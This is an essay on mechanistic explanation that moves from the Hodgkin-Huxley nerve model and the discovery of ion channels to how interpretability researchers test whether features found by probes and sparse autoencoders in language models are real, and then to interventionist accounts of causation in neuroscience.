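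Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the constants to the clamp records, then used the equations to calculate what an unclamped membrane would do. They set the total current to zero, gave the model a brief shock and calculated the voltage step by step. For an impulse travelling along the fibre, they had to guess its speed. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest after the spike.

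| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a travelling impulse | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Peak conductance of the membrane | 31 to 53 mS/cm², depending on conditions | 40 mS/cm² on average |
| Threshold depolarisation | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |

The model also gave the shape and height of the spike, how conductance changed during the spike, and the total movement of sodium inwards and potassium outwards. It reproduced the refractory period, the small responses to shocks below the threshold, and the faint oscillations that follow a disturbance in squid axons. It also reproduced anode break excitation, in which a fibre fires when the experimenter switches off a current that had been holding its inside more negative than usual.

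The calculated spike had too sharp a peak, and the calculated exchange of potassium was too large, for which Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation. But they had not adjusted any constant to fit the spike. With enough adjustable constants, a modeller can fit almost any set of observations, so a match with the data used to set the constants means little. Hodgkin and Huxley set the constants from the clamp records and then tested the model against unclamped fibres, which is a much harder test. They concluded that voltage-dependent changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena".

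### What the fit left open

Hodgkin and Huxley drew a different conclusion about the particles, writing that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind. They reasoned that equations of a very different form could no doubt have described the clamp records equally well, and would probably have predicted the spike equally well.

When building the model, Hodgkin and Huxley could have described sodium conductance with one variable that obeys a more complicated equation, instead of with two variables, m and h. The one-variable version corresponds roughly to a mechanism in which the activating particle changes chemically after it moves, and the two-variable version to one in which a separate particle blocks the way. They chose the two-variable version because it was simpler to apply to their results.

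Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power of n partly for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay in the potassium conductance better, but they thought the improvement was not worth the extra complication. Biologists have since found that the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens. Anyone who read the power as a count of these parts would have got the right number, but from an equation that probably fitted the data less well than one with a higher power.

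The same equations can describe different mechanisms. For example, potassium might pass through a single molecule that has no separate particles but goes through five shapes in order, and only the fifth lets ions through. If its successive forward steps occur at rates 4α, 3α, 2α and α, and its steps back from the second, third, fourth and fifth shapes at β, 2β, 3β and 4β, the conductance of a membrane that starts from rest is exactly gK·n⁴ at every voltage and moment. No measurement of the potassium conductance, however precise, could distinguish this molecule from four independent particles.

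The evidence fits two or more incompatible mechanisms, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. It also arises with artificial neural networks, which can compute the same function in different ways.

### Whether the equations explain

Craver concludes that the equations by themselves do not explain the action potential. He considers the parts that govern n, m and h only a phenomenal model. Balmer's formula is a simple example of such a model. It gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms, as 3645.6 × k²/(k² − 4), where k is a whole number greater than 2. For k = 3 this gives about 6,562, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at those wavelengths. Craver compares Hodgkin and Huxley's variables to the epicycles with which Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets. He also quotes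 the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who remarks that lookup tables could have described the conductances instead.

Craver also argues that an equation does not show which of its variables are causes. The same formula relates a pendulum's length to the time it takes to swing, whether one treats the length as the cause or the effect, but only the first is right. Including laws of physics in the model does not help either. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver (2008) grants that the model looks like an ideal case for the covering-law account, since one can derive features of the spike from laws and background conditions. But he holds, against the philosopher Marcel Weber, that explanations are descriptions of mechanisms.

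Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions flow across the membrane, that these flows make up the current, and that changes in permeability drive the spike. Craver still accepts that this background amounts to a mechanism sketch, and so to a partial explanation. It lacked an account of how the membrane changes its permeability.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that "sketch" is the wrong word, because Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately abstracted from the molecular details. In Levy's reading, the model shows how events at a great many tiny sites add up to the behaviour of a whole axon. This requires assuming only that the membrane contains many gates, each either open or shut and letting one kind of ion through, and that each gate opens or shuts at random, independently of the others, with a probability that depends on voltage.

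The combined conductance of many gates is smooth. If each of 10,000 independent gates has a 35% chance of being open, about 3,500 will be open at once, and that number will typically vary by only about 48, or 1.4%. The axon therefore behaves predictably even though each gate opens and closes unpredictably, and the shape of the gates doesn't affect the total.

Levy says that Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had rejected the main alternative, in which a carrier molecule takes sodium across the membrane, and they had found that warming the axon speeds up the rise in conductance but has little effect on its maximum. That makes sense if heat makes the gates open faster without adding more gates. Levy admits that the temperature result does not exclude every alternative. Better evidence came around 1980, when researchers, without needing to know the channels' structure,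 recorded step-like currents from single sodium channels and found that several hundred of these added together looked like the current across a whole cell.

This shows that a model can leave out molecular structure and still completely answer a question about how the parts add up. It does not justify inferring the mechanism from the fit, because the evidence Levy cites for the gates comes from other experiments. A membrane with no gates, whose conductance changed smoothly everywhere, could in principle obey the same equations.

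*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, is closer to Craver's view. It describes the 1952 account as purely mathematical, with no commitment about the underlying structures. That description is more accurate for the equations than for the paper as a whole, in which Hodgkin and Huxley discuss carriers, charged particles and blocking at some length.

*Potential Controversies* (2017) argues that the equations, including the parts that describe the conductances, make causal claims. It distinguishes curve fitting, in which a researcher runs a stock function such as a straight line through the data, from model fitting, in which the researcher has already proposed which variables depend on which and uses the data to estimate the amounts and rates. The paper counts Hodgkin and Huxley's work as model fitting because they had experimental grounds for making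 conductance depend on voltage and not on current. When they changed the sodium concentration so that the sodium current reversed direction, the current still followed the same time course at the same voltage.

The most telling evidence in the paper is a case in which the equations were wrong. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas used enzymes to remove sodium inactivation from squid axons while leaving the rest of the sodium response in place. The equations give inactivation its own variable, so it made sense that enzymes could remove it separately. But they also make inactivation depend directly on voltage, which turned out to be wrong. *Potential Controversies* argues that if equations can be wrong about the effect of an intervention, they must have causal commitments.

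A refutable model isn't necessarily causal, since a hydrogen line in the wrong place would also refute Balmer's formula. The enzyme experiment counts for more because it concerns the effect of removing one part of the process. But the equations bear on that experiment only if h stands for something removable. Hodgkin and Huxley did interpret h that way, at least tentatively, but Craver could reply that the causal claim comes from this interpretation, not from the mathematics. To that extent, the dispute is about whether "the model" includes their interpretation of the symbols.

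*Potential Controversies* suggests that Hodgkin and Huxley explained the action potential in a "thin" sense, as a pattern of voltage and current, but not in a "thick" sense that includes the molecular processes behind it. This seems right, and it is a reason to grade the model's claims separately, as with Watson's account of protein synthesis. In 1952 the claim that changes in sodium and potassium currents produce the spike had strong support, from direct measurement as well as from fit. The claim that the membrane contains independent gates had some support. The claim that three particles open the way for sodium and another blocks it was a how-possibly account, and Hodgkin and Huxley presented it as one.

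### Describing the phenomenon more fully

Fit cannot single out one mechanism, but it can exclude more of them if researchers describe the phenomenon in more detail. Models that predict the same normal spike in an axon may differ in what they predict would stop the spike, alter it, or happen alongside it. Craver therefore counts all of these as part of the phenomenon that an explanation has to cover.

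The poison tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, and a nerve treated with it does not fire. Setting the sodium conductance to zero in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation likewise removes the rising phase of the spike. A lookup table of the voltage at each moment of a normal spike would fit that spike perfectly, but nobody could use it to work out what the poison does.

Craver's modulating conditions, such as the sodium concentration outside the cell and the thickness of the fibre, change the phenomenon without abolishing it. According to Hodgkin and Huxley, the speed of the impulse is proportional to the square root of the fibre's radius if the membrane and the fluid inside stay the same. A fibre four times as thick should therefore conduct twice as fast. A rival model might match the speed in one fibre and still predict the wrong speed for a thicker one.

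Non-standard conditions, such as a voltage clamp, are ones that an animal would rarely or never meet, but they can show where a model goes wrong. Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that their calculated spike was too pointed because the potassium conductance in the model rose too early. They could check this with anode break excitation, because n is unusually low before the spike and the potassium conductance therefore takes longer to rise. The calculated spike was taller and more rounded, which supported their diagnosis.

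By-products of a mechanism accompany the phenomenon but play no part in it. The absence of an expected by-product ruled out the carrier model on which Hodgkin and Huxley had based their first experiments. In that model, negatively charged carriers at the outside of the membrane move inwards when it depolarises. The relation between sodium current and voltage calculated from the model agreed reasonably well with measurements taken 0.2 milliseconds after a sudden depolarisation. But the carriers' own movement would produce an outward current before any sodium came in. Once Hodgkin and Huxley knew how slowly the sodium current rises, they calculated that this outward current should be large, and their records showed no sign of it.

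The same reasoning applied to the particles that Hodgkin and Huxley put in place of the carriers. Near rest, a depolarisation of 4 millivolts multiplies the sodium conductance by about 2.7. A particle with a single electronic charge would need about 25 millivolts to produce that change, so whatever controls the conductance must behave as if it carried about six charges. Moving that much charge across the membrane should produce a small current in addition to the sodium current. Hodgkin and Huxley saw none, and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the largest sodium current. They kept the idea of moving charges and inferred that the sites where sodium crosses the membrane must be sparse, with many ions passing through each one.

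Later researchers detected this current, which they call the gating charge. In the textbook account it comes from the turning of the charged corkscrew in the sodium channel, and Craver reports that its size matches the charge that the turning would move. As far as anyone knows, it has no function in nerve signalling, so a model checked only against the spike could leave it out and fit just as well, but an account of how the channel senses voltage has to include it. The gating charge rules out any mechanism in which no charge moves, but by 2006 all the competing accounts allowed for it, so it could not by itself show which was right.

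## Evidence that the proposed parts exist

A mechanism can produce a phenomenon only if its parts exist, and a model's close fit to the data doesn't show that they do. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations fit the nerve impulse closely, yet Craver calls the particles they had in mind fictional constructs. He adds that somebody might build a working model of the action potential out of Swiss cheese, but that no reputable journal would accept it as an explanation, because neurons don't contain Swiss cheese.

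Craver gives five criteria that real parts meet:

1. A real part has a stable cluster of properties. A sodium channel has a particular structure, opens at particular voltages and reacts to particular drugs, and these properties go together from one experiment to the next.
2. Researchers can detect it with several methods that work in different ways and rest on different theories.
3. They can use it to change other things. Opening sodium channels, for example, changes the voltage across the membrane.
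4. It is present in the conditions under which the phenomenon occurs, and not only in a contrived preparation or a diseased cell.
5. It is relevant to the phenomenon. DNA is certainly a real part of a nerve cell, but it does nothing to give an action potential its shape.

Testing relevance means intervening on the part or the whole system, whereas the other criteria mostly concern whether the part exists. Craver doesn't consider the list complete and sees no clear threshold at which the evidence becomes sufficient.

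### How the ion channel became an accepted entity

In the 1960s Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille began publishing papers that assumed ions cross the nerve membrane through channels. They took these to be water-filled pores in proteins, with separate pores for sodium and potassium. They also assumed that the pores have gates that swing open and shut, and that drugs physically plug the pores. Hille recalled, in a passage Craver quotes, that at the yearly meetings of the Biophysical Society from 1965 to 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 the biophysicist Kenneth Cole wrote to Hille that he might be "pushing some of your channel arguments pretty far".

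The caution was reasonable at the time, because most of the evidence came from recordings of the current across a large area of membrane. Those recordings were compatible with pores but also with other arrangements, and "channel" was still a filler term for whatever let the ions through.

Drugs provided some of the early evidence. Tetrodotoxin stops the sodium current and leaves the potassium current almost unchanged, while tetraethylammonium does the reverse. This suggested that the two ions take separate routes, but it didn't show that the routes are pores, since a drug could also disable a carrier molecule. In 1973 Armstrong and Bezanilla suppressed the ionic currents, added up many recordings and found the gating current, a small signal of moving charge that Hodgkin and Huxley had looked for without success.

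Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in 1976. They pressed a fine glass pipette against a muscle cell, isolating a patch of membrane so small that it held only a few channels. The current jumped between fixed levels, as it would if gates were opening and closing. The size of the jumps was also evidence against carriers. An open sodium channel passes roughly 1.6 picoamperes, or about ten million ions a second, and no known carrier molecule moves ions nearly that fast.

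In 1984 Masaharu Noda, Shosaku Numa and colleagues worked out the amino acid sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel. The protein has four similar sections, each containing a stretch with a positive charge at about every third position. These stretches were an obvious candidate for the moving charge. When researchers later removed some of the charges by mutation, the channel's opening depended less steeply on voltage. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group used X-rays to determine the structure of a bacterial potassium channel, which has a pore with a narrow filter.

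Each of these methods can mislead. A drug may act on more than one target, purification can damage a protein, and a crystal may hold it in a shape it rarely takes in a living cell. Craver cites the adage that "all techniques stink, but they stink in different ways". If three methods each have a 10% chance of showing a part that isn't there, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong together is 0.1%, but it stays at 10% if the errors all come from the same faulty amplifier.

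Agreement also requires that the methods detect the same thing. In 1986 Noda and colleagues injected frog eggs with RNA for rat brain sodium channels, whose sequences they had also worked out. The eggs developed a voltage-dependent sodium current that tetrodotoxin blocked. This connected the sequence, the current and the poison's effect to one molecule. Strong evidence that a part exists may still leave its activity uncertain. By 1986 it was hard to doubt that the channel was real, but biologists went on disagreeing about how its charged stretch moves.

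### Linear probes

A transformer's neurons and attention heads are known parts of the network, but the existence of its features is still uncertain, much as the existence of ion channels was in 1965. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" is also ambiguous. Researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a combination of neurons, and for what that thing represents, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content, and a researcher may have good evidence that a vehicle exists but be wrong about its content.

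A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run thousands of labelled sentences through the model and record the activations x₁ to xₙ at one layer. Training then looks for weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b that make

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

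positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can read.

Finding information in a transformer's list of numbers for a token doesn't show that the network uses it. Each layer adds to the list without overwriting it, so information can remain there after the last step that depended on it, or without any step ever depending on it. Similarly, physiologists can use the gating current to tell what a nerve's sodium channels are doing, although the current has no known function in the nerve.

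A probe may also learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and training probes to predict it. A probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Probes that were small neural networks did well on both the random labels and real parts of speech. Linear probes were about as good at parts of speech but much worse at the random labels, so their success at parts of speech is better evidence about the activations. However, the control task does not show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds.

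### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to split the activations of the network they are studying into features. Anthropic's researchers used one to extract the more than 4,000 features they reported in 2023.

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and only a few features are active at a time. A list of activations x is then roughly a sum of a few directions:

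x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, and each z is the strength of one feature, usually zero. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the z's from x. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions to produce a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard design, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous z's. A popular alternative, the TopK autoencoder, keeps the k largest z's and sets the others to zero. Researchers call each z, together with its direction, a latent.

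To work out what a latent represents, researchers collect passages that activate it and have a language model describe what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages, or which words in them, activate the latent. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher interpretability score.

Training in both designs is independent of what the network later does with the activations. An autoencoder trained this way would learn the same latents even if someone deleted every later layer. Like a probe, it can therefore find structure that the network never uses.

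### Autoencoders on random networks

If interpretability scores reflect what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the finished models and on three kinds of random model. The first had Pythia's weights from before training. The second replaced every trained weight with noise of the same mean and variance. The third kept the trained embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers at the input and back at the output, and had noise everywhere else.

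As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models, and Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

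A random network can yield interpretable latents because it preserves some of the structure of its input. It converts "papers" into the same numbers each time, so passages that contain the word produce similar activations in later layers. One latent in an untrained model responded to "papers", and the language model described it as that word in contexts such as academic and court documents. In another random model, a latent responded to "small", but its description mentioned adjectives of size in general. Both cases had a vehicle, a direction that tracked a word, but the description of the "small" latent gave it broader content than the examples support.

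Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In the random models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents with a wide spread also had accurate descriptions. So the autoencoders did detect something produced by training, but the average interpretability score did not show it.

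Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Working mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had random, fixed feature directions. The second had random, fixed encoder weights, which largely determined in advance what would activate each latent. The third started with random feature directions and had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees.

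The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. When Korznikov and colleagues used single latents to classify texts by sentiment, language and other properties, the restricted autoencoders reached an accuracy of 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a given property by chance. In an editing test, the experimenter replaces latents for "Paris" with latents for "Tokyo" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on this test, against 0.72 for the ordinary ones.

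Restricted autoencoders with entirely random directions had an editing score of only about 0.6. Ordinary autoencoders accounted for up to 85% of the variance in the activations, those with limited movement for 79%, and those with fixed directions or fixed encoders for only about 60%. The limit on movement also leaves room to learn, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that training an autoencoder achieves nothing.

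Korznikov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related design recovered 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well with the wrong parts, but how often this happens depends heavily on its design.

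### Agreement between autoencoders

Another check is to rerun the search and see whether it finds the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder produced the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

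Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the others. Agreement was higher for smaller autoencoders, longer training and older designs that penalise large latent activations. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement with small autoencoders of that older kind, so no single rate applies to the whole method.

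A feature that only one of two autoencoders finds may still be real. One autoencoder had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A network might have far more features than one autoencoder has latents, in which case each run would find a different sample. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to break down the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

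Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a close match in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Paulo and Belrose found much lower agreement, but they used a different model, autoencoder size and matching rule.

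Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active less often. Removing the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about word fragments and punctuation.

As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in different autoencoders, and that region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents occupied. Two autoencoders might find the same region but divide it into different directions. If so, the evidence for the region is stronger than the evidence for any single latent in it.

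Gerasimov and colleagues used the recurrence of latents across autoencoders to develop an improved method. They pooled the latents from several autoencoders, removed duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Its latents were expected to recur, since they were selected for recurring, but the selection could have made the reconstruction much worse and did not.

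Agreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds shows that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. This is necessary, but much weaker than agreement between independent methods, because ninety-six autoencoders of one design can share a bias, just as electrodes can share a faulty amplifier. Evidence comparable to that for the sodium channel would require a feature to turn up in autoencoders of different designs, in probes and in experiments that alter the network.

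### How to divide a system into parts

Even a part that exists may be the wrong one to include in an explanation. Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* argues that mechanists have no principle for choosing between ways of dividing a system. Her example is a neuron's capacity to release transmitter when it receives some. Textbooks explain this with receptors, channels and vesicles. Somebody could instead divide the neuron into four lengths and say that the transmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases transmitter. This account is true, its parts are organised and each causes a change in the next, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

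Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons pass Craver's tests. Physiologists can measure a quarter-neuron's properties with many instruments, and an electron micrograph doesn't show which of the things in it are components. Physiologists can also change one quarter to affect the next. Quarter-neurons exist in healthy animals. They are even relevant to what the neuron does, because altering a quarter changes the neuron's behavior, and stimulating the neuron changes what each quarter does.

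Requiring parts to be stable does not rule out quarter-neurons, though it looks like a more promising test. A quarter-neuron changes whenever anything inside it does, but its tendency to pass the signal on, which is the property that matters here, lasts as long as the neuron keeps working. Requiring the greatest possible stability would leave mechanists with the particles of physics and exclude the proteins and membranes that biologists refer to. Franklin-Hall also rejects the view that good parts are simply those that scientists use, because it only describes what scientists do.

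Craver meant his criteria partly to separate real parts from fictional ones, and a quarter-neuron ought to pass for that purpose. The objection is still good, because an account can satisfy every test of existence and explain very little.

Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division of a network into parts by how well it helps people to understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so the best division may depend on the purpose. Some researchers hope instead to carve a network "at its joints", into one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only real level.

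This is easier to accept for different levels than for rival descriptions of the same level. Nobody has to choose between a neuron and its channels, since the neuron contains the channels. But if one autoencoder has a latent for legal citations and another has nothing like it in its dictionary, it's fair to ask whether the second failed to capture a real feature or the first produced an artifact.

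Mechanists have often looked to Herbert Simon for a way to pick out parts that depends less on purpose. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them, heat evens out quickly within each room and slowly between rooms, so over a short period one can study each room by itself. A sodium channel is a good part by this standard. Strong bonds hold its protein chain together, and much weaker attractions hold it in the membrane, so it still works when biochemists move it to another membrane. A quarter of a neuron is a poor part because its edge cuts through continuous membrane and fluid, where the two sides affect each other as strongly as neighbouring stretches within the quarter do.

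Near-decomposability can sometimes give a reason to prefer one set of directions in a network over another. Suppose a layer multiplies one quantity, x, by 0.9 and another, y, by 0.5, so neither affects the other. We can also describe the layer with the axes turned by 45 degrees, using u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. The new value of u is then 0.7u + 0.2v, and the new value of v is 0.2u + 0.7v. Both descriptions are exact, but u and v depend on each other, so near-decomposability is a reason to prefer x and y. If the layer multiplied both x and y by 0.9, u and v would not affect each other either, so there would be no such reason to prefer either pair. Some of the unstable latents might come from regions like this, and if so, it would be a mistake to ask which autoencoder found the true features.

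Near-decomposability comes in degrees, and a system may have weak boundaries at several scales, so purpose still helps determine which scale to use. How strongly two parts interact also depends on which of their properties one measures, and Franklin-Hall could ask what makes those the right properties. Neural networks add a practical difficulty. A sparse autoencoder selects directions that are rarely active together, but this does not show how strongly one direction influences another in later layers. To measure that influence, researchers have to change one direction and observe the effect on the others.

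## Evidence from intervention in living systems

Physiologists cut nerves, block receptors with drugs and delete genes to find out what the parts of an animal contribute to its behaviour. These interventions can settle questions that recordings leave open, but they can also mislead, because changing one part of a living body usually affects other parts.

### Ideal interventions

A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down does not start a storm. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, uses this case to explain what kind of change counts as a test of causation. Lowering the reading by lowering the air pressure would make storms more likely, but it would be a bad test of whether the reading causes storms, because the pressure affects storms directly. A good test would set the needle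 by a random process unrelated to the pressure.

Suppose a barometer reads low on 20% of days, and storms follow 70% of the low readings and 5% of the others. Storms then occur on 18% of days. If an experimenter instead sets the needle each morning by tossing a coin, storms will follow about 18% of both the low and the high readings. The position of the needle makes no difference, so the reading does not cause storms.

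Woodward's term for a change like the coin toss is an ideal intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote his four conditions. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y

1. causes X to change;
2. takes full control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it;
3. affects Y, if at all, only through X;
4. is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that works by a route avoiding X.

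An experimenter who nudges the needle while the air pressure still moves it does not have full control. One who checks the pressure before deciding where to put the needle breaks the last condition, because her choices will be correlated with the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the third condition with a drug that has no effect of its own. Giving patients the drug changes whether it is in their bodies, but speeds their recovery through the placebo effect of being treated.

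On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, and a natural event can count as one if it meets the conditions for an ideal intervention.

A negative result must be interpreted more carefully. Woodward discusses a case in which contraceptive pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is another risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, giving women the pill would leave the rate of thrombosis unchanged, even though the pill causes thrombosis. Finding the direct effect would require a second intervention to hold pregnancy fixed.

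### Three experiments on a part and a whole

Testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism usually takes more than one experiment. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) describe the three common kinds of experiment, using the example of how the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. The touch excites a sensory neuron called ALML, whose signal passes through other neurons to the muscles.

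An experimenter can destroy or silence the neuron ALML, touch the worm's head and see whether the worm still reverses. If it doesn't, the worm needs ALML to reverse under those conditions. She can also stimulate ALML with an electric current without touching the head. If the worm reverses, activity in ALML is enough to produce the movement with the rest of the worm in place. Or she can touch the head and record from ALML while the worm reverses, which shows whether the touch that produces the movement also changes the neuron's activity.

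Redundancy can hide a part's role when the part is removed. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, so removing one has little effect unless the body is under strain. Removing either one alone could therefore wrongly suggest that it does nothing. The worm has a second touch neuron, ALMR, which might likewise compensate for the loss of ALML. Stimulation can overstate a backup part's role, because driving it with a current may produce the behaviour even if another part normally produces it. A recording may miss a backup that is idle in a healthy animal, and if both parts are active, it does not show whether the animal needs either.

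Compensation is a change the body makes in response to damage or interference. After surgeons remove a kidney, the other grows over the following weeks and filters more. A mouse that lacks a gene from conception may develop in a way that makes up for the loss, so its health as an adult doesn't prove that the gene is unimportant in ordinary mice. When an experimenter stimulates a neuron, nearby inhibitory neurons may damp the extra activity before it affects behaviour. Recordings from an animal that has adapted to an injury may show activity that an uninjured animal lacks. Fast, reversible interventions reduce compensation by giving the body less time to adjust.

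Side effects of an intervention can make an irrelevant part look important. A lesion may cut fibres that were only passing through the area, and a drug may make an animal too drowsy to perform. Stimulation can push a part into a state it never otherwise reaches. Craver and colleagues point out that stimulating the worm's touch neuron ALML strongly enough can kill the neuron, whereas brushing the worm with a hair cannot.

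A recording can mislead by picking up a by-product of a mechanism rather than a part of it. Brain scanners, for example, detect changes in blood flow that accompany mental tasks. Craver says in his 2007 book, quoted by Baumgartner and Casini (2025) in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, that these changes are not part of the mechanism for the task, because preventing the increase in blood flow would not stop a person performing it. An inhibition experiment can therefore reveal that an activity is only a by-product, which a recording cannot do, but a recording can show that the activity occurs without artificial stimulation.

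### How rats and mice remember places

In a 2001 chapter, *Discovering Mechanisms in Neurobiology*, Craver and Darden analysed the search for the mechanism of spatial memory. In the multilevel account they examined, an animal finds its way using a map of its surroundings in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. It forms the map by strengthening synapses there, and this strengthening depends on a protein called the NMDA receptor.

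The NMDA receptor is a channel that lets calcium into the receiving cell only when the transmitter glutamate is bound to it and the cell is already depolarised enough to drive out the magnesium ion that blocks the pore. The calcium starts a chain of reactions that can strengthen the synapse for hours or longer, an effect called long-term potentiation. Since the receptor opens only when the sending and receiving cells are active together, it seemed well suited to storing associations, such as the one between a landmark and a location.

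The first evidence for the hippocampal map came from recordings. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported on 76 hippocampal cells in rats that could move about on a platform. Eight fired only or mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. Later researchers recorded from many of these "place cells" at once and could estimate a rat's position from their firing. As with a linear probe, decoding the position did not show that the rat's brain used the information.

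Richard Morris developed a task that made it easier to test rats' memory. He put rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface, so they had to locate it using landmarks in the room. In 1986 he and his colleagues pumped AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, into the fluid-filled spaces of rats' brains. Treated rats learned the platform's location more slowly. When the experimenters removed it, untreated rats searched mostly where it had been, while treated rats searched there much less. The drug also blocked long-term potentiation in the hippocampus.

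A blind or weak rat would also have trouble finding the platform. To address this, Morris's group used a second task, in which rats chose between two visible platforms by appearance. Rats on AP5 learned this normally, so the drug had not simply left them unable to see, swim or learn. But the drug could have spread well beyond the hippocampus, and the two tasks might differ in more than their use of spatial memory.

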